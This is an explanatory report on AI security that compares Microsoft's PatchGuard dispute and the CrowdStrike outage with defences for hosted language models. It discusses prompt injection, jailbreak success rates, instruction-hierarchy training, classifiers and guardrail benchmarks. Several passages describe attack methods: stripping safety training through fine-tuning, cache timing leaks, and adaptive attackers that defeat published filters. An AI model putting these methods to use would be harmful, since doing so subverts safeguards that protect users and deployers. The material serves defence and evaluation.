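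The rule may have applied equally to everyone, but analysts quoted by IT World Canada pointed out that Microsoft lost nothing by obeying it, since it sold no products of the kind PatchGuard interfered with. McAfee, however, overstated its case. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* called Samenuk's letter dishonest for giving the impression that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista. The commentary argued that Microsoft had left PatchGuard out of the 32-bit versions largely out of consideration for firms like McAfee.

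The dispute ended through competition law. After guidance from the European Commission, Microsoft's general counsel Brad Smith announced changes on 13 October 2006, according to Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006). Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but add documented interfaces that let security products get what they needed from the kernel without altering it. It would also let a rival's control panel send security alerts in place of Microsoft's. It never agreed to the certified key that Symantec wanted, and a statement in BetaNews' *MS to McAfee* ruled out any bypass.

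CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* reported that Symantec doubted the interfaces existed. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the research firm Gartner did not expect them until 2008, and then only in incomplete form. By 2007, McAfee had seen early versions. In eWeek's *McAfee Lauds Microsofts Vista SP1 Security Overhaul* (2007), McAfee's research chief said that the company was "totally pleased" with the direction and that its intrusion-prevention product would work on 64-bit Vista again.

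This outcome looks reasonable. The maker kept control of its most sensitive component, and the specialists got a supported way to do their work. But it took a regulator, and the Commission was concerned with whether rivals could compete and didn't have to decide whose design was safer.

### Microsoft starts selling protection

The vendors were suspicious of PatchGuard partly because Microsoft had begun to compete with them. Vista's start-up screen prompted users to sign up for OneCare, Microsoft's own antivirus service, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee, Symantec Hit Back Against Changes To Windows*. In Hines's *Back in the Doghouse* (2006), antitrust analysts predicted that Microsoft might soon have to defend itself to regulators again. John Pescatore of Gartner thought that locking the kernel was badly needed and years late, but he told Hines that everyone would have praised PatchGuard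 if Microsoft sold no security products. He said the playing field wasn't level because Microsoft did sell them and only Microsoft could modify the kernel.

The broader complaint is that a company selling protection against flaws in its own software can profit from leaving them unfixed, since they give customers a reason to buy the protection. Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, made a similar accusation against the security vendors. He said they wanted a less secure Windows "to keep the patients sick so they can keep serving up the medicine".

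Both accusations describe a real incentive. Antivirus firms gained if Windows stayed weak, but they had no power to keep it that way. Microsoft could have done so, but it had far more to lose if customers gave up on Windows.

Microsoft later built a full antivirus program, Defender, into Windows and stopped charging home users for basic protection, which answers much of the complaint for them. In April 2026, Windows Latest reports, the company said that Defender is enough for most people who keep Windows updated and download from trusted sources, but conceded that businesses may need central management and more advanced monitoring. Organisations could still pay Microsoft extra for better security features, one of which became very important in 2023.

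### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023 a hacking group with links to the Chinese government began reading mail in Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft hosts for other organisations. The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US government body with members from industry, was set up to investigate major incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the group got in.

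When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a signed token that proves who they are. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key was also meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open corporate ones. Together these mistakes gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

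The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department's security staff had written an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" to monitor a log of who was opening which mail. The department could read that log only because it had bought a premium licence, so a customer on a cheaper plan would not have had the same evidence. The board recommended that cloud companies provide the logs needed to detect intrusions at no extra charge.

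The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left an inaccurate public statement about the cause uncorrected for months, and it still did not know how the group had got the key at the time of the review. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved, which is roughly the advice Gates had given in 2002. Robert Joyce, who sat on the board, wrote afterwards in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort from Microsoft, including a programme called the Secure Future Initiative.

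This is strong evidence that an in-house security team, however good, depends on leaders who continue to prioritize security. Microsoft had invented a much-admired process for checking its own work, yet it still let security become less of a priority. It is weaker evidence for handing the job to a specialist. No outside firm could have retired the key or fixed how Exchange Online checked tokens, and the shared responsibility models that cloud companies publish would leave such work with the supplier. The outsider who helped most was a customer with access to the right data.

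### A bad update at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike is a specialist security firm whose product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. In 2024 part of Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel as a driver. PatchGuard did not prevent this, because it stops software from altering the kernel but allows approved drivers to run there with full privileges.

In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the data that Falcon uses to detect malware. The data triggered an error in the driver, and computers crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, as reported in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that ran critical services. No attacker was involved, and The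 Stack attributed the crashes to CrowdStrike's failure to spot a bug.

Samenuk had warned in 2006 that relying on one company's approach, meaning Microsoft's, would make everyone fail at once. A similar failure came instead from a specialist whose software ran on a small share of the world's computers. A security product needs a lot of control over a machine to detect and stop malware, so its own mistakes can do serious damage.

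The outage is an argument for giving security products no more privilege than they need and for testing their updates on a few machines first. It isn't a good argument for avoiding specialists altogether, because Falcon presumably also stopped attacks, and nobody can say how much damage those would have done.

Microsoft both accommodated security firms and tightened its own control over Windows. It met the firms in September 2024, and SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reported a plan to let their products work outside the kernel. In June 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Microsoft required firms in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Techzine's *Microsoft is blocking legacy Windows drivers* reports that in April 2026 Windows began withdrawing default trust from old drivers that their makers had signed without Microsoft's direct involvement.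 Before applying the stricter rule to a machine, Windows checks whether it would break anything.

The largest change came on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced that the Windows endpoint security platform was available to everyone on Windows 11. The platform lets a security product run in "user mode", as ordinary applications do, while Microsoft's code does the delicate work inside the kernel. Windows notifies the product of activity involving files, running programs, the settings registry and certain internal objects. The product then applies its own rules and, in supported cases, can ask Windows to block the activity.

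IlSoftware.it warns that a product in user mode can still hang, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule, although Windows should be able to recover more easily. Vendors don't all have to leave the kernel at once, and Microsoft has published a schedule for eight of them. CrowdStrike is one of Microsoft's partners.

This extends the 2006 bargain. It should make another outage of that kind less likely, but specialists that adopt the platform will depend more on a competitor. If Windows doesn't report a certain type of event, a product without its own driver may not be able to detect it. Pescatore's worry about fair competition therefore still applies.

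### How far the comparison with AI holds

Only Microsoft could repair Windows, and only the developer of a closed model can retrain it, though anyone running an open-weight model can try to retrain that. A Windows fix had to reach each customer's computer before it worked, whereas a developer that hosts its model can change it for everybody at once. In this respect a hosted model is more like Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, than like Windows. The supplier can fix a problem quickly for all its customers, but it can also expose all of them with one mistake. Customers can do little about the service itself except monitor what the supplier lets them see.

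AI security specialists have a harder time seeing inside the products they protect than McAfee did. Antivirus firms installed their software on the customer's machine, next to what it protected. With a hosted model, an outside firm sees only the model's input and output text and the wrapper's actions, unless the developer grants it more access. AI specialists therefore start with less access to the product than Symantec had after PatchGuard.

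Security firms can still watch what an agent does. In March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced tools for detecting threats from AI agents on the computers where they run commands and open data. It called the endpoint (the user's machine) the "epicenter" of AI security, a claim in which it has a commercial interest because it sells endpoint security. The basic point is sound, because when an agent copies files on a laptop, software on that laptop can monitor the copying. However, CrowdStrike also says agents' actions are often indistinguishable from a legitimate user's. If the email assistant forwards ten messages, a monitor on the laptop may have trouble telling whether the employee wanted that.

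The analogy is weakest for fixing flaws. A typical Windows flaw sat in particular lines of code. A programmer could correct those lines, confirm that the attack no longer worked, and search the rest of the code for the same mistake. Much of Microsoft's lifecycle and its bulletin counts relied on this. Prompt injection has no faulty line to correct, so a developer can't report that its model went from 40 flaws to 9. It can report how often a certain set of attacks succeeded, but that rate may not be a good guide to how the model handles other attacks.

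Outside defences have a better long-term case in AI than they had on Windows. Microsoft could hope to make its software secure enough that most home users needed nothing else, and by 2026 it was telling them so. A model developer can't promise the same if David C is right that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. But a specialist's filter may not work either. If it looks for known wording, it can miss new attacks, much as a list of virus signatures can miss new viruses.

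Parts of the lifecycle still apply to AI systems. The wrapper, tools and permissions around a model are mostly ordinary software, so their makers can scan, review and repair them in the usual way. Leaving out the email assistant's sending tool follows the lifecycle's rule of switching off what most users don't need. David C's advice to work out the worst an attacker could do is a form of threat modelling.

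Frequent model changes make the old routine harder to follow. Microsoft held its final review two to six months before a product was finished, and the software had to be stable by then. AI developers release new models several times a year and can adjust hosted models between releases, so the results of an outside test may apply to a model that customers no longer use. Testing therefore has to be more frequent and partly automatic. The rule Microsoft adopted after the CrowdStrike outage would be useful to both sides. A developer could try a changed model on a few customers first, and a guardrail firm could do the same with a new filter. A filter that wrongly blocked every email would make the assistant unusable, even though it wouldn't crash anyone's laptop.

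The last difference is the number of suppliers. If Samenuk's 97% was right, Microsoft's built-in protection could cover nearly every desktop in a company. No AI developer's training covers the mix of models that Liu Yan described. AI developers have begun to sell their own security products, but a specialist that works with every model has an advantage that antivirus firms mostly lacked. Such a specialist also becomes a shared point of failure, as CrowdStrike was in 2024.

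The European Commission could press Microsoft to open its interfaces because Microsoft dominated the desktop. A security firm that wants better access to a hosted model may find it harder to get that kind of help from a regulator, because model developers compete with one another. But the firm's customers would have more leverage than Windows users did, since they can threaten to move to another developer.

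## Which defences can only the model developer provide?

A company that rents a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, limit what it can access and monitor what it does, but cannot retrain it, look inside it or change how the developer's machines handle requests. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, 50 of which proposed a defence. By its count, customers can deploy 20 of those defences themselves, and the other 30 need the operator of the service, which for a closed model is usually the developer.

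Most of the 30 have little to do with stopping an attack like the one on the email assistant, although they seem to give the developer most of the work.

### What the 50 defences are for

Zhou and colleagues searched academic databases for work up to June 2026. They narrowed 2,316 records to 91 studies, then added 29 by following citations and running extra searches. One author labelled every study by the attacker it considered and what it tried to protect. For defences, the author also labelled whether a customer could deploy them without the operator's help. A second author independently labelled a random 30 of the studies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was respectable, ranging from 0.71 to 0.94. But whether a customer can deploy a defence was among the labels they agreed on least, so a few defences could plausibly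 belong in the other category.

They also deliberately took only representative studies from the large literature on jailbreaks and prompt injection, while trying to find everything on neglected subjects such as dishonest operators. The proportion in the field may therefore differ from the 30 out of 50 in their collection.

Of the 30 defences that need the operator, 14 protect customers against the operator itself, and four are watermarks or fingerprints for tracing a model or its output. Only eight are meant to keep the model behaving as intended under attack. Customers can deploy 12 of the 20 defences in the whole collection that have this aim. They can deploy seven of the ten defences against instructions planted in material the model reads.

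So customers lead on the number of defences where this dispute is fiercest, but the count doesn't show how well those defences work, or whether one good training method protects better than a dozen filters. It treats OpenAI's training against planted commands the same as an encryption scheme that needs about five minutes to produce one token. Researchers tried only 15 of their 50 defences on a commercial service. Only five of the 20 defences of the model's behaviour were fully tested against attackers who adapted to them.

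### Training a model to rank its instructions

The best-known developer defence is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks the sources of text in a prompt. The company's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then text returned by tools, such as the contents of an inbox. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the hierarchy the first attempt to deal with prompt injection through training.

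Wallace and colleagues wrote artificial examples in which these sources conflict. For instance, the standing instructions might forbid sending mail outside the company, while an email contains a request to do so. The right answer summarises the email and sends nothing. They trained GPT-3.5 to imitate the right answers, then trained it further with rewards based on human preferences. After enough examples, the model tends to follow the higher-ranked source, even in conflicts that were not in its training.

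Later methods, such as StruQ and SecAlign, put reserved markers around the data and train the model to ignore any instruction between them. A customer could add markers to a prompt, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a model not trained on them may disregard them. The same paper rules out hierarchy training for its own chatbot defence because it requires access to the model's internals.

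Some developers do sell customers a limited form of retraining, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer adjusts a private copy of the model. Selling this access is risky. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who used OpenAI's own retraining service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Retraining on harmless examples also weakened the model's safety. Developers therefore have a decent reason to keep this access narrow, which leaves most of the training to them.

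### Practising against an automated attacker

Ranking is only as good as its examples, and people write examples slowly. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to produce attacks automatically. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against an opponent that is also improving.

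An outside firm could train an attacker of this kind, and some probably have. But when its attacker finds a trick that works on a closed model, the firm can only report it or write a filter for it. The developer can train the model to resist the trick and perhaps others like it. OpenAI says new robustness training made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

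In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. When the attacker's instructions were hidden in emails, web pages or files, the average failure rate was 3.77%, roughly 75 times as high. The higher rate is the relevant one for an email assistant, because it mostly reads text written by other people.

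A developer that trains its model against one automated attacker and then tests it with the same attacker has the same problem as the engineers who tested against attacks they had thought of themselves.

### Classifiers and accounts

A developer can also run classifiers, smaller models that sort text into allowed and forbidden, alongside the main model. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of rules. Zhou and colleagues report that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

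Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for agents, called auto mode. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes probes that check what the model reads for planted instructions, and a classifier that then reviews risky actions before they happen.

It isn't obvious that only the developer can provide a defence that uses a model to classify text. Zhou and colleagues list Constitutional Classifiers as needing the operator, but they list Llama Guard and WildGuard, which use much the same technique, as something customers can deploy. Specialist firms also sell their own versions. The developer does have an advantage when a defence works on the model's internal state. Circuit Breakers, for example, redirects the internal patterns that go with harmful output, which a firm that sees only text can't do.

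The better reason for developers to run classifiers is to guard against jailbreaks. A criminal who rents a model to write malware is both deployer and user, so he won't buy a guardrail against his own misuse. Only the developer, or whoever hosts the model for it, can impose a filter that the criminal can't remove.

Developers differ widely in how well they protect their models against jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok, while the searches that found nothing cost over $14,200. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so a clean result doesn't prove that a new technique would fail. But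 the gap suggests that Grok's and Gemini's developers had left out protections that other developers already had.

These filters also block legitimate work. Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers block requests for help with tasks such as penetration testing, which many security staff do for a living. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the protection was as strong as before. If the protection is as strong, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

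The developer also knows which account sent each request. If someone rewrites a forbidden request two hundred times from one account, the developer can notice the pattern even if each version looks harmless by itself. It can then slow the account down or close it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both monitoring and blocking among the company's protections for released models. Knowing the customer also lets a developer relax the rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards.

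Monitoring accounts helps much less against prompt injection. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email does not need an account with the developer, and the account used to carry it out belongs to the victim company. The developer might notice the same hidden instruction in several customers' email, which a security firm protecting only one company could not, but the developer would have to inspect all those customers' traffic.

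### Repairs to the service

Some weaknesses lie in the service around the model, where customers can do almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that used log-probabilities, which some services returned to show how likely each possible next token was. Researchers reconstructed one layer of OpenAI's production models this way for less than $20. Developers then restricted the feature, which removed the weakness for every customer at once. In this case they were protecting their own property, but they have the same control over faults that expose customers.

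Shared caches are one such fault. To save computing, a service may store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way. The second request then gets a faster answer, so a stranger can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send the guess, and use the response time to check it. An audit of 17 commercial services in late 2024 found this kind of caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. The operator can fix this by giving each customer a separate cache, though this makes some replies slower. Customers can't fix it themselves because they can't see the cache.

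New releases can also bring new weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

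### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany their models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% attack success rate for a single attempt on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some attacks or situations were much harder than others and repetition helped less in those cases. The lower rates are mildly reassuring, but a stranger can send an email assistant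 a hundred emails for almost nothing.

The table covers attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's system card, as VentureBeat reported them. Gray Swan built the mid-2026 benchmark and Anthropic published the results, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last two rows come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

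| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, operating a screen, safeguards off | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, operating a screen, safeguards on | – | – | 57.1% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | – |
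| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026 | – | 16.5% (15) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026 | – | 20.0% (15) | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, late 2026 | – | 2.3% (15) | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker, late 2026 | – | 94.3% (15) | – |

Rows from different tests are not comparable because the attacks and settings changed. The setting made a large difference for Opus 4.6, which gave way to most attackers when it operated a screen but stopped all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

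On the same tracker, attackers succeeded about forty times as often against Nvidia's Nemotron as against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that the developer's work matters a great deal, although it doesn't show how much of the difference came from training and how much from any filters Google runs with its hosted model. Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it has dealings with companies it ranks. Anthropic uses its attack tool, and Nvidia helped it develop new benchmarks, though Nvidia still ranked last.

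OpenAI's own figures look better than Gray Swan's. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol worked. That is an average over attacks, while the 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, so both could be right. But the tests also rank the models differently. OpenAI found Sol the weakest of its three GPT-5.6 models against hidden instructions, while Anthropic's system card has it as the strongest, so a customer choosing among the three would have conflicting rankings to go on.

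In another test, a large public competition reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), 464 people made some 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least occasionally, with failure rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The centre at NIST that tests AI models and its British counterpart both took part. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, so this was more a joint exercise than an outside check.

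Cisco tested 15 models against attacks made in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 3.6% of single messages and 16.2% of conversations, and against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% and 24.7%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, which is the kind of protection it sells. The test used models without surrounding products, so it supports adding defences but provides little evidence about who should supply them.

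### What training cannot settle

The most impressive result for a developer is Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 3.70% of the time against the bare model and in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero out of 129 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. That bound assumes the scenarios fairly represent what real attackers will try, but real attackers will try other methods once they know the defence.

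Attackers who tailor their methods to a specific defence often get past it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although the inventors of most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

The underlying problem is the single stream of tokens that David C described, and Zhou and colleagues agree that current models enforce no boundary within it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy a training objective, not something the architecture guarantees. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) traces the problem to how a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

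OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks against its browser agent to 1%, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would need to know the company's rules. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, and the email asks for last quarter's invoices. The employee has given the email's requests her own authority, so ignoring them would be a mistake. If the email instead asks for the payroll file, the right answer depends on whether this accountant handles payroll. The model developer cannot know that, so although it can set general safety policies, the company has to write the rules for its own assistant.

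### Checking which model answered

All these defences depend on the developer serving the model it advertises, with the protections it describes. Zhou and colleagues put the promise into two conditions that should hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(x) = π(τ(x))

The service's range of possible answers should match that of the model the customer is paying for, apart from small differences caused by hardware. The charge should equal the number of tokens the service used multiplied by the published price. A customer who sees one answer at a time cannot tell whether either condition holds.

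Customers have some reason to check that a host is running the model it advertises. In mid-2024 Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers followed a different pattern from those of the weights Meta had released. A host may compress a model to save money and think the change harmless, so the difference doesn't prove dishonesty. But if a company hires testers to attack its assistant and the host later compresses the model, the test results may no longer apply. Billing is even harder to check, because providers of models that reason before answering charge for hidden tokens, often more than ten times the number in the answer.

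Ten of the 50 defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from the operator, and customers cannot adopt any of them on their own. Eight let the operator run the model without seeing the customer's text. Only two of those eight have run on a model with seven billion parameters or more, which is small by current standards, and both are far too slow for an email assistant. A ninth produces a mathematical proof that the operator ran the right model. Each proof takes up to 15 minutes, and the method has handled models of up to 13 billion parameters.

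The tenth is practical. Some of Nvidia's chips can seal off a computation from the machine's owner and issue a signed statement of what is running. For most requests, this adds less than 7% to the processing time. Apple uses a similar system for its cloud service and publishes the software images, so outsiders can compare them with what the hardware reports. For a hosted model, the obstacle is mainly the operator's willingness, because customers can't switch the feature on or check the statement unless the operator lets them.

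Customers acting alone have six weaker options. Five disguise sensitive words before sending a prompt, which hides names better than it hides the prompt's topic. In the sixth, a test used by Gao and colleagues, the customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from one source. With about ten samples per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time. Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only test whether the service has changed since an earlier date. The test can't show whether the earlier version was the right one or whether the customer was billed correctly.

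Some substitutions are official policy. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 answer it, and discloses that it does so. Anthropic also disclosed in the Fable 5 system card that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models. Willison (2026) highlighted that passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. An engineer who gets a poor answer has no good way to tell whether the question was too hard for the model or Anthropic had limited its help.

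## What can specialist firms and deployers do without the developer?

Everything that passes between a hosted model and the rest of the office goes through the wrapper. A deployer, or a firm it hires, can therefore use the wrapper to block text that looks like an attack, or to limit what happens once an attack has worked on the model.

Independent tests of the first approach are fairly discouraging. The second is more promising, but it needs someone who knows what the assistant should be allowed to do.

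### Guardrails that read the text

Many guardrails against prompt injection are small classifiers. The wrapper sends each email to the classifier before the model reads it, and drops the email if the classifier's score is above a threshold. The classifier needs only the email's text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) calls this the cheapest defence to deploy.

Products add different features to the classifier. According to *AgentGuardian* (2026), Lakera Guard combines trained detectors with rule-based filters, while LLM Guard, from the specialist firm Protect AI, also removes personal data and passwords. Non-specialists supply products too. Microsoft and Amazon offer guardrails through their cloud services, and Meta, a model developer, publishes a detector called Prompt Guard.

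Buyers have had few neutral comparisons of guardrails. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O* that a guardrail vendor published one index of 24 systems and listed its own products at the top of most categories. The three, who do not sell guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters caught 93% to 96% of harmful requests and answers, about the same as the best general-purpose models acting as judges, and specialised filters typically ran about five times as fast. General-purpose models were usually better at spotting jailbreaks but slower, and the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. These results suggest that a specialised filter can be worth buying.

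Detectors do worse in Liu's results because Liu tested them on the kind of text an agent's filter has to check. Most benchmarks use prompts and documents, whereas an agent mostly receives records, lists and confirmation messages from its tools. Liu ran 15 detectors on the tool outputs of two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. A third benchmark, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code.

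The two middle columns of the table show how each detector handled harmless AgentDojo text at its normal setting. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless text and counted the injections it still caught.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
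| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message saying that a password had been updated. An agent that dropped everything PIGuard flagged would fail more than half its AgentDojo tasks even without an attacker. PIGuard still does very well on BIPIA, probably because its makers trained it on more than 1,100 BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, which led both workplace tests, had no training data in common with any of the benchmarks, but its makers had trained it on text like an agent's. A buyer therefore learns little from a benchmark score unless the benchmark resembles what its own agent reads. Meta's detector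 did much better on the workplace tests than Protect AI's, so a specialist's filter isn't necessarily better than a developer's.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for an email assistant. If 200 employees each receive 50 emails a day, the filter blocks about 100 harmless ones daily. The rate may be much higher for some subjects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect) but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They picked difficult prompts, so the figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, but a company's own security staff would probably notice the problem first. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that LLM Guard caught none of the attacks in a set of hard cases with false alarms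 limited to 1%.

All of these tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve defences: three that added instructions to the prompt, three that trained the model to resist attacks, four filters, and two that relied on a check the attacker was not supposed to know about. An automated attacker got past Protect AI's filter, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

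The automated attacker could see each filter's score and adjust its attacks, which a stranger sending email usually can't do. Many of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose business doesn't depend on outside filters. But the defences that involved training the model fared just as badly, and Model Armor is a Google product. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences was a sandbox or a permission system.

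### Limits on what the agent can do

A tool gateway sits between the wrapper and the tools. It reads each tool request from the model, including the tool's name and details such as the recipient's address, and allows or refuses the request by a fixed rule, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. For example, a rule that the assistant may send mail only to colleagues would stop the ten messages from leaving the company by email, however cleverly the attacker had worded the instructions. To keep the data inside the company, the assistant must also have no other way of sending it out.

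The gateway works better if the agent has its own identity. If the assistant logs in as the employee, it can open everything the employee can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. If it has its own account, the company can limit it to one mailbox and one folder, and can withdraw that access without locking out the employee. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed passwords, told a security conference in August 2026 that "nothing that's not human should have a password" (SC Media, 2026). He wanted systems to check what an agent is trying to do as well as its identity.

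A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It doesn't need access to the text either, but whoever installs it needs control of the machine where the agent's tools run. A company can sandbox an assistant that runs on its own laptops, but only the developer can sandbox an agent that runs entirely on the developer's servers.

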